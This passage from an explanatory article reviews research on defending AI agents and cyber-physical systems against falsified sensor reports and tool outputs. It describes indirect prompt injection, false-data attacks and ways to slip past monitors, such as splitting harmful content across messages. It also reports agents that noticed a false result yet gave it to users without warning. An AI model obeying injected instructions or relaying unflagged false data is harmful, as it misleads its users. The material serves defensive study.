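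The method represents this set as a zonotope, which consists of all points c + Hz, where c is the centre, H is a matrix, and each number in z lies between −1 and 1. In one dimension a zonotope is an interval, and in two it is usually a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. Zonotopes are convenient because the possible states one step later, including the effects of noise, also form a zonotope.

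For each suspicious sensor, the defender calculates the range of readings consistent with the trusted sensors. If the model and the noise limits are right, any reading outside that range is false. To push false readings outside the range, the defender adds an exposure input, a small extra command that moves the system off its expected path. The simulated attacker knows the system, the ordinary controller and the alarm threshold, but fakes readings to match the path the system would have taken without the extra command.

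At each step, the defender chooses the extra command that best separates the readings an uncompromised sensor could give from those the attacker would send. The two sets of readings are zonotopes, and their separation is the factor by which both must be scaled about their own centres to just touch. The sets don't overlap if this factor is above 1. For example, intervals centred on 0 and 10 with half-widths of 2 and 3 have a separation of 2.

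Tian and colleagues simulated a drone whose satellite navigation and laser rangefinder (lidar) were under attack, while its inertial unit and barometer were trustworthy. The attacks pulled the drone off course without setting off an ordinary chi-squared detector. The table shows how long the method took to flag each attacked sensor, at ten steps a second.

| Attack strength | Satellite navigation | Lidar |
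|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 steps | 46 steps |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 14 steps |

The stronger attack was easier to expose, so an attacker has to limit the harm to stay hidden. The satellite receiver also reports velocity, which the trusted inertial unit measures directly, and this may be why the method exposed the receiver first. No trusted sensor measures the drone's horizontal position, so uncertainty about that position grows over time and gives an attacker more room to falsify it slowly.

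The extra commands could accelerate the drone by up to 2 m/s² along each axis, about 15 times the acceleration needed to follow its planned circle. This limit was still below the 2.94 m/s² that would have guaranteed separation in the advance calculation. The probing also began when the attack did. In practice, a defender wouldn't know to start probing during an attack that raises no alarm, so they would have to probe at regular intervals. The simulation doesn't show how soon the trusted sensors would have exposed the attacks without the extra commands.

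An attacker who knows about the probing can do better than the simulated attacker. The method calculates the extra command by a fixed, non-random rule, so an attacker who can read the trusted sensors might predict it. An attacker who adds an offset to genuine readings doesn't need to predict the command, because those readings already show the drone's response to it. Only the comparison with the trusted sensors can then catch the offset, and only once the offset exceeds the uncertainty.

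The method also depends on correctly identifying which sensors to trust. If the attacker controls a sensor in the trusted set, the defender's ranges are wrong, and the method may accept false readings or flag accurate ones as false.

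## How well do layered checks protect the sensor data an AI agent reads?

A sensor outside the attacker's control helps only if the attacker can't make it give false readings too, and only if the system gives its readings enough weight. Research on self-driving cars, which combine several sensors, showed that both conditions can fail, although many engineers expected the combination to defeat an attack on any one sensor.

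In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested a system that estimates a car's position from satellite navigation, motion sensors and lidar. In 71% of cases, even the most effective false satellite signals moved the estimate by less than half a metre. But when the estimate was temporarily uncertain, the system gave the false signal more weight, and the error could grow until the system rejected the other sensors' accurate readings.

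In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed that a specially shaped object on the road could escape detection by both cameras and lidar, because an object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar scan. In tests on recorded driving scenes, systems that combined the two sensors missed such objects more than 90% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles, still describes the threat to combined sensors as emerging.

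An AI agent may depend on sensor data even more heavily, because it often reads sensor reports as text and can't observe anything for itself.

### A language model that schedules drones

Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, simulated three drones that collect data from 20 sensors on the ground. Every five seconds, a small language model decides which sensor each drone should visit. It reads a report with three numbers for each sensor:

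- the backlog, which is the number of data packets waiting for collection
- the energy left in the battery
- the path loss, which is how much the radio signal weakens on its way to the drone, in decibels.

A sensor can store 60 packets. It gains an average of 2.6 packets, and at most four, in each five-second slot. A successful visit collects 24 packets. A mission's score is the number of packets lost because a sensor was full plus the number of failed transmissions, so lower is better.

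The attacker wants the drones to visit the wrong sensors. To make a sensor look more urgent, the attacker multiplies its reported backlog by a factor κ and divides its reported energy and path loss by κ. The attacker does the opposite to make a sensor look less urgent. This is cruder than the illusory attacks on learning agents, which show the agent a complete and consistent false world. But the false readings can still be possible values, such as 45 packets for a backlog of 15.

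The defence has five layers. The first three check the report, and the last two limit the damage if a false report gets through or the checks keep rejecting reports.

1. **Signature and range.** The module that writes the report attaches a code computed from the report, the time slot, a counter and a secret key. This is a provenance check, which tests who produced the data and whether anyone altered them in transit. The counter prevents an attacker from resending an old report. The same layer rejects values that are physically impossible.
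2. **Independent predictions.** The system predicts each path loss from the drones' planned routes and the sensors' positions. It predicts each battery level from the last accepted level and the sensor's record of visits.
3. **Conservation of packets.** The system checks whether the change in a sensor's backlog fits the number of packets that the drones collected.
4. **Schedule repair.** If the language model's schedule would leave a sensor without a visit for more than 18 slots, the system sends a drone to a neglected sensor instead. It also limits how many visits any two sensors can receive.
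5. **Fallback.** If at least four of the last five slots contained a rejection, a simple fixed rule takes over from the language model. It favours sensors within reach that have waited longest and had large backlogs in the last accepted report. This layer also keeps a log that reveals later tampering.

Homaei and colleagues tested these layers against a ladder of attackers, each able to pass the check that stops the one before.

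| Attacker | Ability | Layer that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | Alters reports in transit but has no key | Signature |
| Signer | Controls the module that writes and signs reports | Independent predictions |
| Backlog-only | Signs reports and changes only the backlog, which has no independent prediction | Conservation of packets |
| Adaptive | Knows the first four layers and stays within their limits | Schedule repair and fallback |

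### How much falsification each check allows

The randomness monitor for a single sensor checks that sensor's own errors for unusual patterns. The drone checks compare a report with physical limits or with information from other sources, so we can calculate how far an attacker can falsify the report before a check flags it.

The range check allows path losses from 73.44 dB, for a drone directly above a sensor with a clear view, to 97.21 dB, for an obstructed link to the opposite corner of the area. Even an attacker who moves a value from one end of the range to the other changes it by a factor of only 97.21/73.44, or 1.324. In normal operation the sensors had much less room than this. The average limit over the test slots was 1.019, because at least one targeted value was usually close to a boundary. (The deployed range is slightly wider to allow for noise, which raises the worst case to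 1.380.)

This limit assumes that the attacker scales all three quantities by the same factor. An attacker who knows the range can stop the path loss at the edge of that range and still triple the backlog. Against the signer, the range check therefore caught nothing at any strength tested, including κ = 3. It also can't stop an attacker from moving a backlog or energy level towards zero, because zero is always a possible value. The figures also depend on the size of the area. For a region 2 km across instead of 100 m, the worst-case factor rises to 1.654.

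The geometry check predicts the path loss, so it can detect changes within the allowed range. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 dB. To keep false alarms at about 1% of slots across all 20 sensors, the system raises an alarm when any sensor differs from its prediction by more than 1.877 dB. At the lowest possible path loss, dividing by κ produces a difference this large when

κ = 73.44/(73.44 − 1.877) = 1.026.

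Larger path losses reach the threshold at a smaller κ, so the check should catch every attack that multiplies path loss by a factor κ of 1.026 or more. In simulation, it caught 10% of attacks in their first slot at κ = 1.01, 77% at κ = 1.02, and all of them at or above the predicted limit of 1.026.

This calculation requires the drones to follow their planned routes and the radio model to be accurate. If the predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 2 dB, the limit rises to 1.108, and at 4 dB it rises to 1.236.

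Like the water-tank detector in the first section, the battery check can miss a slow falsification. The system therefore also compares the total change over five slots with the energy the sensor should have used. An attacker can still shift the reported level by about 0.05 J per slot, which adds up to roughly 1.5 J out of 50 over a whole mission.

The conservation check works out how many packets must have arrived since the last report:

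implied arrivals = backlog now − (previous backlog − packets collected).

The implied number of arrivals must lie between zero and four. Suppose a sensor holds 30 packets, a drone collects 24, and none arrive. An honest report falls from 30 to 6, a drop of 24. A report that triples the backlog falls from 90 to 18, a drop of 72. Since the drone collected only 24 packets, the tripled report implies 24 − 72 = −48 arrivals, which is outside the allowed range.

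In this system, the range check would reject a backlog of 90, since a sensor can hold only 60. But the conservation check also catches smaller factors. If the attacker multiplies a backlog of 36 by 1.5, the reported backlog falls from 54 to 18 after the same visit, and 12 of those 36 packets are unexplained.

The case most favourable to the attacker is four packets arriving during the visit, when the real backlog falls by 20 and the reported one by 20κ. The reported drop can't exceed the 24 packets collected, so κ can be at most 1.2. If no drone visits the sensor, the reported backlog must not grow by more than four packets. Four packets arrive in about a quarter of slots, and any κ above 1 then sets off the alarm.

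These results need several assumptions:

- The counts of collected packets are honest. They come from the drones over a separate link, and an attacker who could falsify both could make the numbers agree.
- The defender knows the maximum number of arrivals exactly, and arrivals sometimes reach it. If the assumed maximum is too high, an attacker can exaggerate the backlog of an unvisited sensor without an alarm.
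- The attacker multiplies the backlog by a constant factor above 1, and the sensor holds enough packets for a full collection.

An attacker who wants to hide a backlog has an easier task. They could keep reporting five packets for a sensor that no drone visits while its real backlog grows to 50. The implied number of arrivals would be zero in every slot, which the rule allows. The simulated attackers falsified reports only by scaling them, so the experiments don't show how much harm a frozen report would do. Schedule repair would still limit the harm, because a drone would have to visit the sensor eventually.

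### Why detection made the mission worse

The signature check rejected every report that the interceptor altered, and the prediction checks rejected every report from the signer. The conservation check rejected about 59% of reports at κ = 1.05 and all of them at κ = 3. When an attack kept exaggerating a backlog by 5% or more for a full mission, the checks always rejected at least one report.

False alarms were rare. Without an attack, the signature check rejected 0.1% of reports and the prediction checks rejected 1.2%. An earlier version of the prediction checks had a 4.6% false-alarm rate because one rejection could lead to others. After a rejection, the system compared the next battery reading with an old one, and the two could differ by 8.4 J because of a visit in between. Homaei and colleagues fixed this by skipping the comparison when the earlier reading was a replacement for a rejected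 one.

But good detection didn't mean less damage. The table shows the average cost over 30 simulated missions, with κ = 3 for the interceptor and the signer. The last column gives the share of slots in which all three drones went exactly where the attacker intended.

| Attacker | Active layers | Cost in packets | Attacker's schedule followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.9 | – |
| None | All five | 41.0 | – |
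| Interceptor | None | 125.0 | 6.6% |
| Interceptor | Signature and range | 224.0 | 0.1% |
| Interceptor | Signature, range and fallback | 89.4 | 0.2% |
| Interceptor | Schedule repair only | 93.1 | 6.9% |
| Signer | Signature and range | 126.4 | 7.0% |
| Signer | Signature, range and predictions | 220.1 | 0.2% |
| Signer | All five | 89.6 | 0.2% |
| Backlog-only | All five | 40.9 | 0.1% |
| Adaptive | All five | 43.2 | 0.1% |

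Against the interceptor, the signature and range checks took away the attacker's control of the schedule but raised the cost by 79%. Against the signer, adding the prediction checks raised the cost by 74%. The cost rose because, after rejecting a report, the system gave the language model the last accepted one. As the attack continued, that report soon became badly out of date and no longer showed which sensors were filling up. A falsified report was probably more useful than a frozen one, since scaled backlogs still rise and fall with the real ones.

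An attacker who only wants to cause damage can therefore benefit from setting off the alarm. This result applies to replacing rejected reports with old ones, the only replacement Homaei and colleagues tested. The system could instead fill in a rejected path loss with its own prediction.

Schedule repair, by contrast, detected no false reports, and the attacker got the intended schedule as often as before, but the damage from the attack fell by 37.5%, from 85.0 packets to 53.2. The attack works by keeping drones away from sensors that are filling up. In attacked runs without schedule repair, at least one sensor had gone more than 18 time slots without a visit in 39.5% of slots. Schedule repair finds such sensors from the record of visits, which the attacker can't change by falsifying a report. A sensor gains about 47 packets in the 18 slots after a drone empties it, so a visit by then usually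 comes before it overflows.

This layer changed the schedule in only 59 of 900 slots, so a few well-chosen visits were enough to help. The limit on visits to any two sensors never took effect. The attack changed which sensors went without visits but hardly changed how concentrated the visits were.

The fallback rule reduced the cost to about 89 packets by ignoring the current report, which is only slightly better than schedule repair alone. It had to run the drones in more than 93% of slots, so the language model was hardly involved.

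The adaptive attacker stayed within the limits and did little damage. The stronger of its two versions ran a copy of the language model, tried eight false reports per slot and chose the one expected to lose the most packets in that slot. An average of 43.2 packets were lost with this version and 40.7 with the weaker one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two of the 30 missions were much worse, with 47 and 57 extra packets lost. An attacker that planned several slots ahead might do this much damage more often.

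With all five layers active, the signer did far more damage than the adaptive attacker, even though the system detected every false report from the signer. An attacker who doesn't mind being detected can therefore do more damage with the obvious attack. A defender can reduce the remaining damage by improving the fallback rule, but making the detectors more sensitive wouldn't help.

Homaei and colleagues also tested an attacker who inserted a false record into the language model's memory of past decisions. None of the checks on reports detected the false record, but it didn't raise the cost.

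These results come from simulations with one small model. In a separate test with a simple rule-based scheduler, the same kind of attack raised the cost from 34 packets to 474, so the weakness isn't specific to language models.

### Conservation laws on city streets

The conservation check works because packets can't vanish. People can't vanish at a street corner either. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, used this fact to check pedestrian counters in Melbourne. (Homaei is an author of both studies.)

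The 58 pedestrian counters in the study cover only 1.18% of the city's street segments, counting each direction separately. An attacker who controls several counters can therefore invent a flow of pedestrians and make all the false counts agree with it. A detector that looks for unusual patterns may find nothing wrong, for the same reason that false data injection passes the residual check in a power grid.

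The defence is a model that estimates the flow on every street, including those without counters, and corrects itself each hour when new counts arrive. Its detector combines two errors:

score = (prediction error)² + λ × (conservation error)².

The prediction error is the difference between the reported and predicted counts, in units of normal noise. The conservation error measures the imbalance between the estimated flows into and out of each junction, after allowing for people who enter or leave buildings and stations. The weight λ sets how much the conservation error matters.

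The researchers simulated attacks on five counters, using two years of real counts. They set each detector's threshold so that it gave false alarms in about 1.1% of hours. The table shows the median time to the first alarm. CATCH was the strongest of the existing detectors in these tests.

| Detector | Counts reduced by 20% | Coordinated false flow | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATCH | 14 hours | 93 hours | More than a week |
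| New model, λ = 0 | 15 hours | 95 hours | More than a week |
| New model, λ = 10 | 13 hours | 31 hours | 64 hours |

Adding the conservation error made little difference to detecting the simple attack but a large difference to detecting the coordinated one. The 64-hour delay in the last column is weak evidence of detection. If false alarms were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% per hour would raise one within about 63 hours half the time, even without an attack. An F1 score that compares the times of the alarms with the times of the attack is better evidence. For the white-box attack, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57 when the researchers added the conservation error.

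The researchers also measured how much damage a white-box attacker could do without raising an alarm. An attacker who controlled one counter could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic when λ was 0, and 4.3% when it was 10. The conservation check thus removed 54% of the damage, a share the researchers call the attack margin. (The visibility margin instead measures evidence per unit of harm.) With 20 counters, about a third of the total, the damage fell only from 62.8% to about 51%, an attack margin of 19%. An attacker with that many counters can invent a flow that nearly balances at every junction.

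These margins are based on the best attacks that a step-by-step search found against each detector. The search may have missed stronger attacks against the detector with the conservation check because that problem was harder, so the true margins could be smaller.

The benefit depended on the real street map. When the researchers linked streets by distance instead of by walking routes, the margin for five counters fell from 39% to 9%. The detector still caught many of the simple attacks because nearby counters tend to rise and fall together, but an attacker can easily make false counts follow the same pattern.

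The benefit also depended on limiting how many people the model could include as entering or leaving buildings. Without a limit, the model could account for any imbalance by adjusting that number. The drone defence needs a known maximum number of arriving packets for the same reason. In both systems, an attacker can hide false data in the unmeasured flow, so a looser limit on that flow weakens the conservation check.

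Real events can also look like attacks. The researchers ran the detector on counts from the pandemic, when pedestrian traffic fell by about 90%. It raised a false alarm in 42% of hours in the first month. Its threshold adapts to recent data, and it took 19 days to settle, whereas with a fixed threshold it never settled. But a threshold that adapts to a real change might also adapt to a false one that an attacker introduces slowly enough.

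### One false report among many true ones

Connected vehicles can warn one another about objects that some of them can't see. A hijacked vehicle could hide an approaching car from the others, or invent one, while reporting everything else correctly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, designed a detector called SABER for this kind of attack.

Earlier methods such as MATE give each vehicle one trust score based on all its reports. Suppose this score is the share of correct reports, starting from one imaginary correct report and one imaginary false one. A vehicle that reports 19 objects correctly and hides one in each of ten frames has 190 correct reports and 10 false ones. Its trust is 191/202, or about 95%, and would stay near 95% however long the attack lasted. Fisher's method has the same problem, since several tests with unremarkable results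 can mask one with an alarming result.

SABER keeps a separate score for each vehicle-object pair. In the simplified example, the score for the hidden object is 1/12, or about 8%. A vehicle's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score under assessment, so correct reports about other objects don't help the attacker.

Taking the lowest of many scores could cause many false alarms, since every vehicle makes some mistakes. SABER therefore first uses a CUSUM test to find pairs with repeated errors about nearby objects. It then compares the vehicle's reports on those objects with those from other vehicles, and gives more weight to contradictions when the other vehicles provide strong evidence.

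The researchers tested SABER on simulated traffic scenes with three to five vehicles, one of them hostile. The table shows how often each method flagged the hostile vehicle after a ten-frame attack on a single object, with the share of honest vehicles flagged in brackets.

| What vehicles share | Attack | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of objects | Hide an object | 97.2% (14.5%) | 90.3% (3.5%) |
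| Lists of objects | Invent an object | 11.4% (10.1%) | 100% (5.6%) |
| Processed sensor data | Hide an object | 94.7% (26.0%) | 85.9% (1.3%) |
| Processed sensor data | Invent an object | 34.3% (20.7%) | 87.6% (1.4%) |

MATE caught slightly more attacks that hid an object, but it flagged many more honest vehicles. It did poorly on invented objects because it counts the hostile vehicle's own reports as evidence that the object exists. SABER leaves a vehicle's reports out of the evidence used to judge it. When the researchers put them back in without changing the threshold, detection fell from 90.3% to 5.5% for hidden objects and from 100% to zero for invented ones. Adjusting the threshold could restore the detection rate, but only with more false alarms than the full method produces.

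On an attack that disturbs the whole map of shared sensor data to hide an object, another method called LUCIA caught 90.9% of attackers, compared with 85.9% for SABER. LUCIA did much worse on attacks that changed the data only near the target.

None of the attacks was designed to evade SABER, and some simple changes to them might work. SABER needs several frames to collect evidence. When vehicles shared lists of objects, it caught 100% of attackers who invented an object for ten frames, but only 26.6% of those who did so for seven frames and 1.2% for five. An attacker could also switch from one object to another, because SABER scores each object separately and doesn't add up evidence across them.

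A hostile vehicle could also claim that an object is outside its field of view instead of denying that it exists. Liu and colleagues did not test this because it withholds information without giving a false report. SABER also needs enough honest vehicles with a view of the disputed location. In the tests with invented objects, at least two honest vehicles could see where the object was supposed to be. With only one, SABER may be unable to tell whether the honest or the hostile vehicle is wrong.

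## How well do combined checks protect the tool outputs an AI agent reads?

The drone reports in the previous section had a fixed format and obeyed physical laws, so the defence could check them against predictions. Most AI agents read far more varied material, such as web pages, emails, database records and the results of programs they run. A tool output is anything that a program, database or service returns to the agent that called it. An attacker who can alter a tool output can misuse it in two ways.

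An attacker can tamper with a tool output in two ways. The first is to hide an instruction in it, such as a line on a web page that orders any agent reading it to forward the user's emails to a stranger. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the page's text in the same form. The second is to insert false data, such as a wrong price, with no instruction. The agent then does what its user asked, but using the wrong price. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and other computer systems, lists the two as separate threats.

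A filter for hidden instructions can miss false data. Such a filter is usually a small language model trained to recognise text that gives an agent instructions. If an attacker changes a price from 60 to 110, the record still contains no instructions for the filter to detect.

A filter's alarm on plain data may have nothing to do with whether the data are true. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that false alarm rates on normal tool outputs ranged from 0% to over 90% across filters. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of normal outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents. Those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. A combined check that raises an alarm whenever any detector does would also flag at least 30.1% of those outputs if it included this filter at the same threshold, however good the other detectors were. Defenders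 therefore need to set thresholds using normal tool outputs rather than ordinary text.

### Three checks on an invoice

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. It receives an invoice with two items, costing 40 and 60, and a total of 100. It applies three checks:

- The sum check tests whether the items add up to the total.
- The range check tests whether every amount lies between 0 and 500.
- The order check compares the invoice with the purchase order, which is the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price.

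An attacker wants the company to pay 150.

| What the attacker changes | Sum check | Range check | Order check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total, to 150 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The second item, to 110, and the total, to 150 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The same amounts on both the invoice and the purchase order | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The sum check works only if the attacker is careless or can't change the whole invoice. Anyone who controls every number on it can make the numbers agree, just as false data injection in a power grid produces readings that fit a possible state of the grid. The range check catches only extreme amounts. If the attacker can change nothing but the invoice, the order check catches every false amount by itself, and the other two help only with invoices that have no purchase order.

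An attacker who controls both records passes all three checks. An attacker who changes the bank account that receives the money, but not the amounts, also passes unless the purchase order lists the account too. A filter for hidden instructions would not flag any of these cases.

### How often false data mislead agents

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured how often this kind of attack leads agents to a wrong answer. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, an agent must answer a question about a small table, such as which store had the highest revenue. The agent calls a tool that reads the table or runs a calculation on it. Another program then alters the result before the agent sees it, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The tool call still appears to have succeeded, and the result is in the normal format. The table itself doesn't change, so the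 agent can still find the right answer by rereading it.

Some of the alterations changed numbers, for example by scaling a total or reversing the sign of a change. Others changed what the numbers meant, for example by swapping the labels of two groups or giving an outdated description of a column. The main test gave 118 tasks to a GPT model in three frameworks, which are software packages that connect a language model to its tools.

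| Framework | Success on clean data | Success on corrupted data | Runs in which a false result reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. This understates the effect of receiving false data, because in 14% to 26% of the runs the agent received no false result. If those runs succeeded as often as the clean ones, success in the remaining runs fell by about 30 to 53 points.

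The effect varies by model. On 34 numerical tasks in LangGraph, the success rate fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, to 38% for Qwen3.6-35B and to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These aren't the strongest models available, and most of the tables had fewer than a dozen rows, so the figures may not hold for other models or for real business data.

The weakness extends beyond tables. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with false results from web search, from a second language model and from a program that runs code. None consistently resisted false results from all three. Some agents questioned a result, and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning.

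### Does checking again help?

Tao and Yin also tested three remedies with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. Each runs the agent twice and keeps the second answer. In the simplest, the second run doesn't see the first answer. In the other two, the second run receives the first answer as an unverified claim and has to check it against the data. One of these two adds a checklist that covers units, denominators, labels and similar points.

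| Remedy | Success on corrupted data | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
| Check of the first answer | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| Check with a checklist | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

A plain second attempt did better than an explicit check, perhaps because the first answer biased the run that checked it, but part of the gap may come from the automatic scoring. When people scored 20 of the tasks by hand, the success rate for the plain check rose from 80% to 100%, the same as for the second attempt.

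The more important reason for the good results is that the altering program corrupted only the first suitable tool output in each task, so the second run could read clean data. An attacker who controls a tool has no reason to stop after one false output.

In a separate experiment, Tao and Yin used 24 questions about public tables to compare a fresh attempt with a review of the earlier work, running each twice per question. When the second stage had clean data, agents answered correctly in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. When all the relevant data were false again, each method scored 0 out of 48. In a larger set of runs where later results could also be false, Tao and Yin counted 101 cases in which an agent made a check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned false data.

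This fits the invoice example, where the agent can catch the false invoice by checking it once against a genuine purchase order, but gains nothing by rereading it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found that instructions to verify gave the best overall balance among the remedies it tested, but such instructions can help only if the agent has a reliable source to check against.

### Classifiers that read tool traffic

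An operator can also monitor the traffic between an agent and its tools. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on sessions labelled normal or attacked. One version used only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the responses were. Another used embeddings of the text of each request and response.

With metadata alone, the AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the content, it was between 0.89 and 0.975, depending on the type of classifier. The attacks mostly changed what the messages contained rather than which tools the agent used, so metadata was little help in detecting them. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best classifier had an AUROC of only 0.78.

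In one test run, a content classifier caught 82% of the 77 sessions in which the attacker had falsified only tool outputs. It caught 87% when the attacker had altered both requests and outputs, but 37% when the attacker had altered only requests. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single value in a request, such as a file name, barely changes its embedding. Changing 60 to 110 on an invoice is a similarly small edit, so the 82% detection rate may not apply to it.

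Three other features of the study limit what a defender can expect:

- All the attacked sessions in the main collection came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.
- The best classifier caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. If 10 of 1,000 sessions were attacks, it would catch about 9 and raise about 70 false alarms.
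- It judges a session only after the session ends, when the agent may already have paid the invoice.

Zavrak describes a version that combines metadata with content but gives no results for it. The tests also included no adaptive attacker.

### Signals from inside the model

Another approach is to monitor the agent's own language model with a hidden-state probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained such probes on normal AgentDojo runs to predict whether the model's next tool call would be wrong. They tested the probes on normal runs and under three kinds of attack.

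The probes were compared with simpler measures of uncertainty, including entropy, which is high when the model gives similar probabilities to many possible next words. Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in all twelve combinations of three models and four conditions, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. The largest gap was for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under an attack that overrides the system's instructions, where entropy scored 0.76 and the probe scored 0.43. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate wrong calls as safer than correct ones.

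Bhandari and Lingthep compared these signals but didn't combine them, and they used attacks fixed in advance. A wrong tool call also differs from false data. An agent that reads a false invoice and pays the stated amount may be making the correct call given that invoice, with no uncertainty.

### Monitoring each step and tracing the numbers

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors only on normal runs to track each step an agent takes, including the text it produces, the tools it calls and the errors it receives. Dubey then introduced failures such as endless loops, broken tools and corrupted documents. These were faults, not attacks by someone trying to avoid detection.

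Two of the monitors had different strengths. One predicts the next step and adds up its prediction errors over time, like the CUSUM detector, so it does well when a failure has time to develop. The other measures how unusual the current step looks, with little use of earlier steps. Of 1,002 introduced failures, both monitors caught 372, only the first caught 273, only the second caught 57, and neither caught 300. An any-alarm rule would have caught 70%, compared with 64% for the first monitor and 43% for the second, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

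Dubey instead combined the two monitors with learned weights. Judging by the share it caught in each group, this combination detected about 600 of the failures (60%), fewer than the first monitor alone. Its average AUROC across datasets was slightly higher than either monitor's (0.83 vs. 0.80 and 0.81), but on seven of the eight datasets it did no better than the better of the two monitors. The combination is therefore mainly useful to a defender who doesn't know in advance which monitor will suit the task.

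Both monitors often missed corrupted content because the agent kept behaving normally. Dubey added measurements of the tool outputs themselves, such as how closely a result matches the question and whether its format is valid. Used as a separate alarm, these measurements raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58% without losing any earlier detections. Detection reached only 45% when the new and old measurements shared one false-alarm budget, and 32% with a learned combination.

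Exact checks did better than any of the statistical monitors on the failures they covered. One check, which recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool outputs it received, caught 60% of failures on one set of runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 normal runs. On the same runs, a statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised 11 false alarms. The pair of checks caught 93% of failures on 120 later runs, again with no false alarms. This is the clearest benefit from combining checks in any of these studies, because one check catches arithmetic mistakes, the other catches skipped steps, and neither uses up a false-alarm budget.

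But these checks find the agent's mistakes, not false data it receives. A related check requires every amount the agent states to appear in a tool output or follow from one by arithmetic. If the false invoice gives a total of 150, an agent that reports 150 passes. Dubey states that this kind of monitoring can't detect a wrong number in the right format, and that detecting one requires an outside reference. The paper gives no results for an adaptive attacker.

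Dubey also measured a language model that reviews the agent's work. This reviewer caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases, so the two are complementary on these faults. However, in a simulation based on the reviewer's measured accuracy, reviewing only the runs that the monitor flagged saved much of the cost but lost more than half of the reviewer's detections.

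### Harm spread over several messages

A session can be harmful even if no single message in it looks suspicious. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 signals in five groups, covering the current prompt, the session so far, the proposed tool call, the surrounding data and patterns across several turns. The simulated attackers mainly aimed to read private files and send them out of the system.

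All five groups of signals together had an F1 score of 0.81. The group for patterns across turns scored 0.76 alone, and leaving out the group for surrounding data raised the combined score to 0.82. Elsewhere the paper gives the full detector's score as 0.76, so the benefit of combining all the groups is small and uncertain. Yu and colleagues generated the attacks from templates containing the kinds of pattern their signals measure, which favours the detector. They didn't test it against an adaptive attacker. The number of turns a detector read made the clearest difference. One that used a language model to read only the current turn scored 0.26, and one that read the last three turns scored 0.71.

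Hu and Wang (2026) found in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that an attacker can split harmful content over several messages so that a monitor that reads one message at a time misses it. In one test, a detector for hidden instructions had an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the pieces still contained clues, but about 0.50 when each piece looked normal.

They also proved that the limit on every possible test applies to each message separately. If no set of possible messages is more than 2 percentage points more likely in an attack than in normal traffic, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches at most 3% of the attack messages, whatever method it uses. A monitor that reads all the messages together isn't subject to this limit, but in Hu and Wang's tests, joining the text didn't help unless the monitor also recognised how the pieces fitted together.

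False data can build up in the same way. If the order check tolerates differences of up to 2 for rounding, fifty invoices that are each 2 too high cost the company 100 without an alarm. A CUSUM test on the differences would catch this.

### Independent sources and provenance

The checks most likely to expose a plausible false number compare it with another source or establish where it came from. For example, the agent could look up a price in two databases and stop if they disagree. This works only if the attacker can't falsify both. Two websites that copied the same false figure will agree, and so will two tools that read the same corrupted database. Tao and Yin's experiment with clean and false second readings supports the general principle, but it didn't test agreement between independent sources because the second reading came from the same table.

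A provenance check, such as the signature on the drone reports, could also protect tool outputs. In ToxicBench, a program inserted the false values after the tool had finished. If the tool had signed its results with a key that this program didn't have, a signature check would have caught every alteration, including swapped labels that look entirely normal. But it wouldn't catch a false value in the original database or an attacker who controls the tool itself, like the signer in the drone tests.

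The two checks therefore cover different attacks. A signature exposes changes made in transit, even if the agent has no second source, and a second source can expose a tool that signs false data. To evade both checks, an attacker would have to control the second source as well as either the tool or what it reads. This conclusion follows from what each check does, but none of the studies described here measured how well the pair works with real tools. Records from real tools differ for innocent reasons, so a strict comparison could raise many false alarms.

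### What the agent does with an alarm

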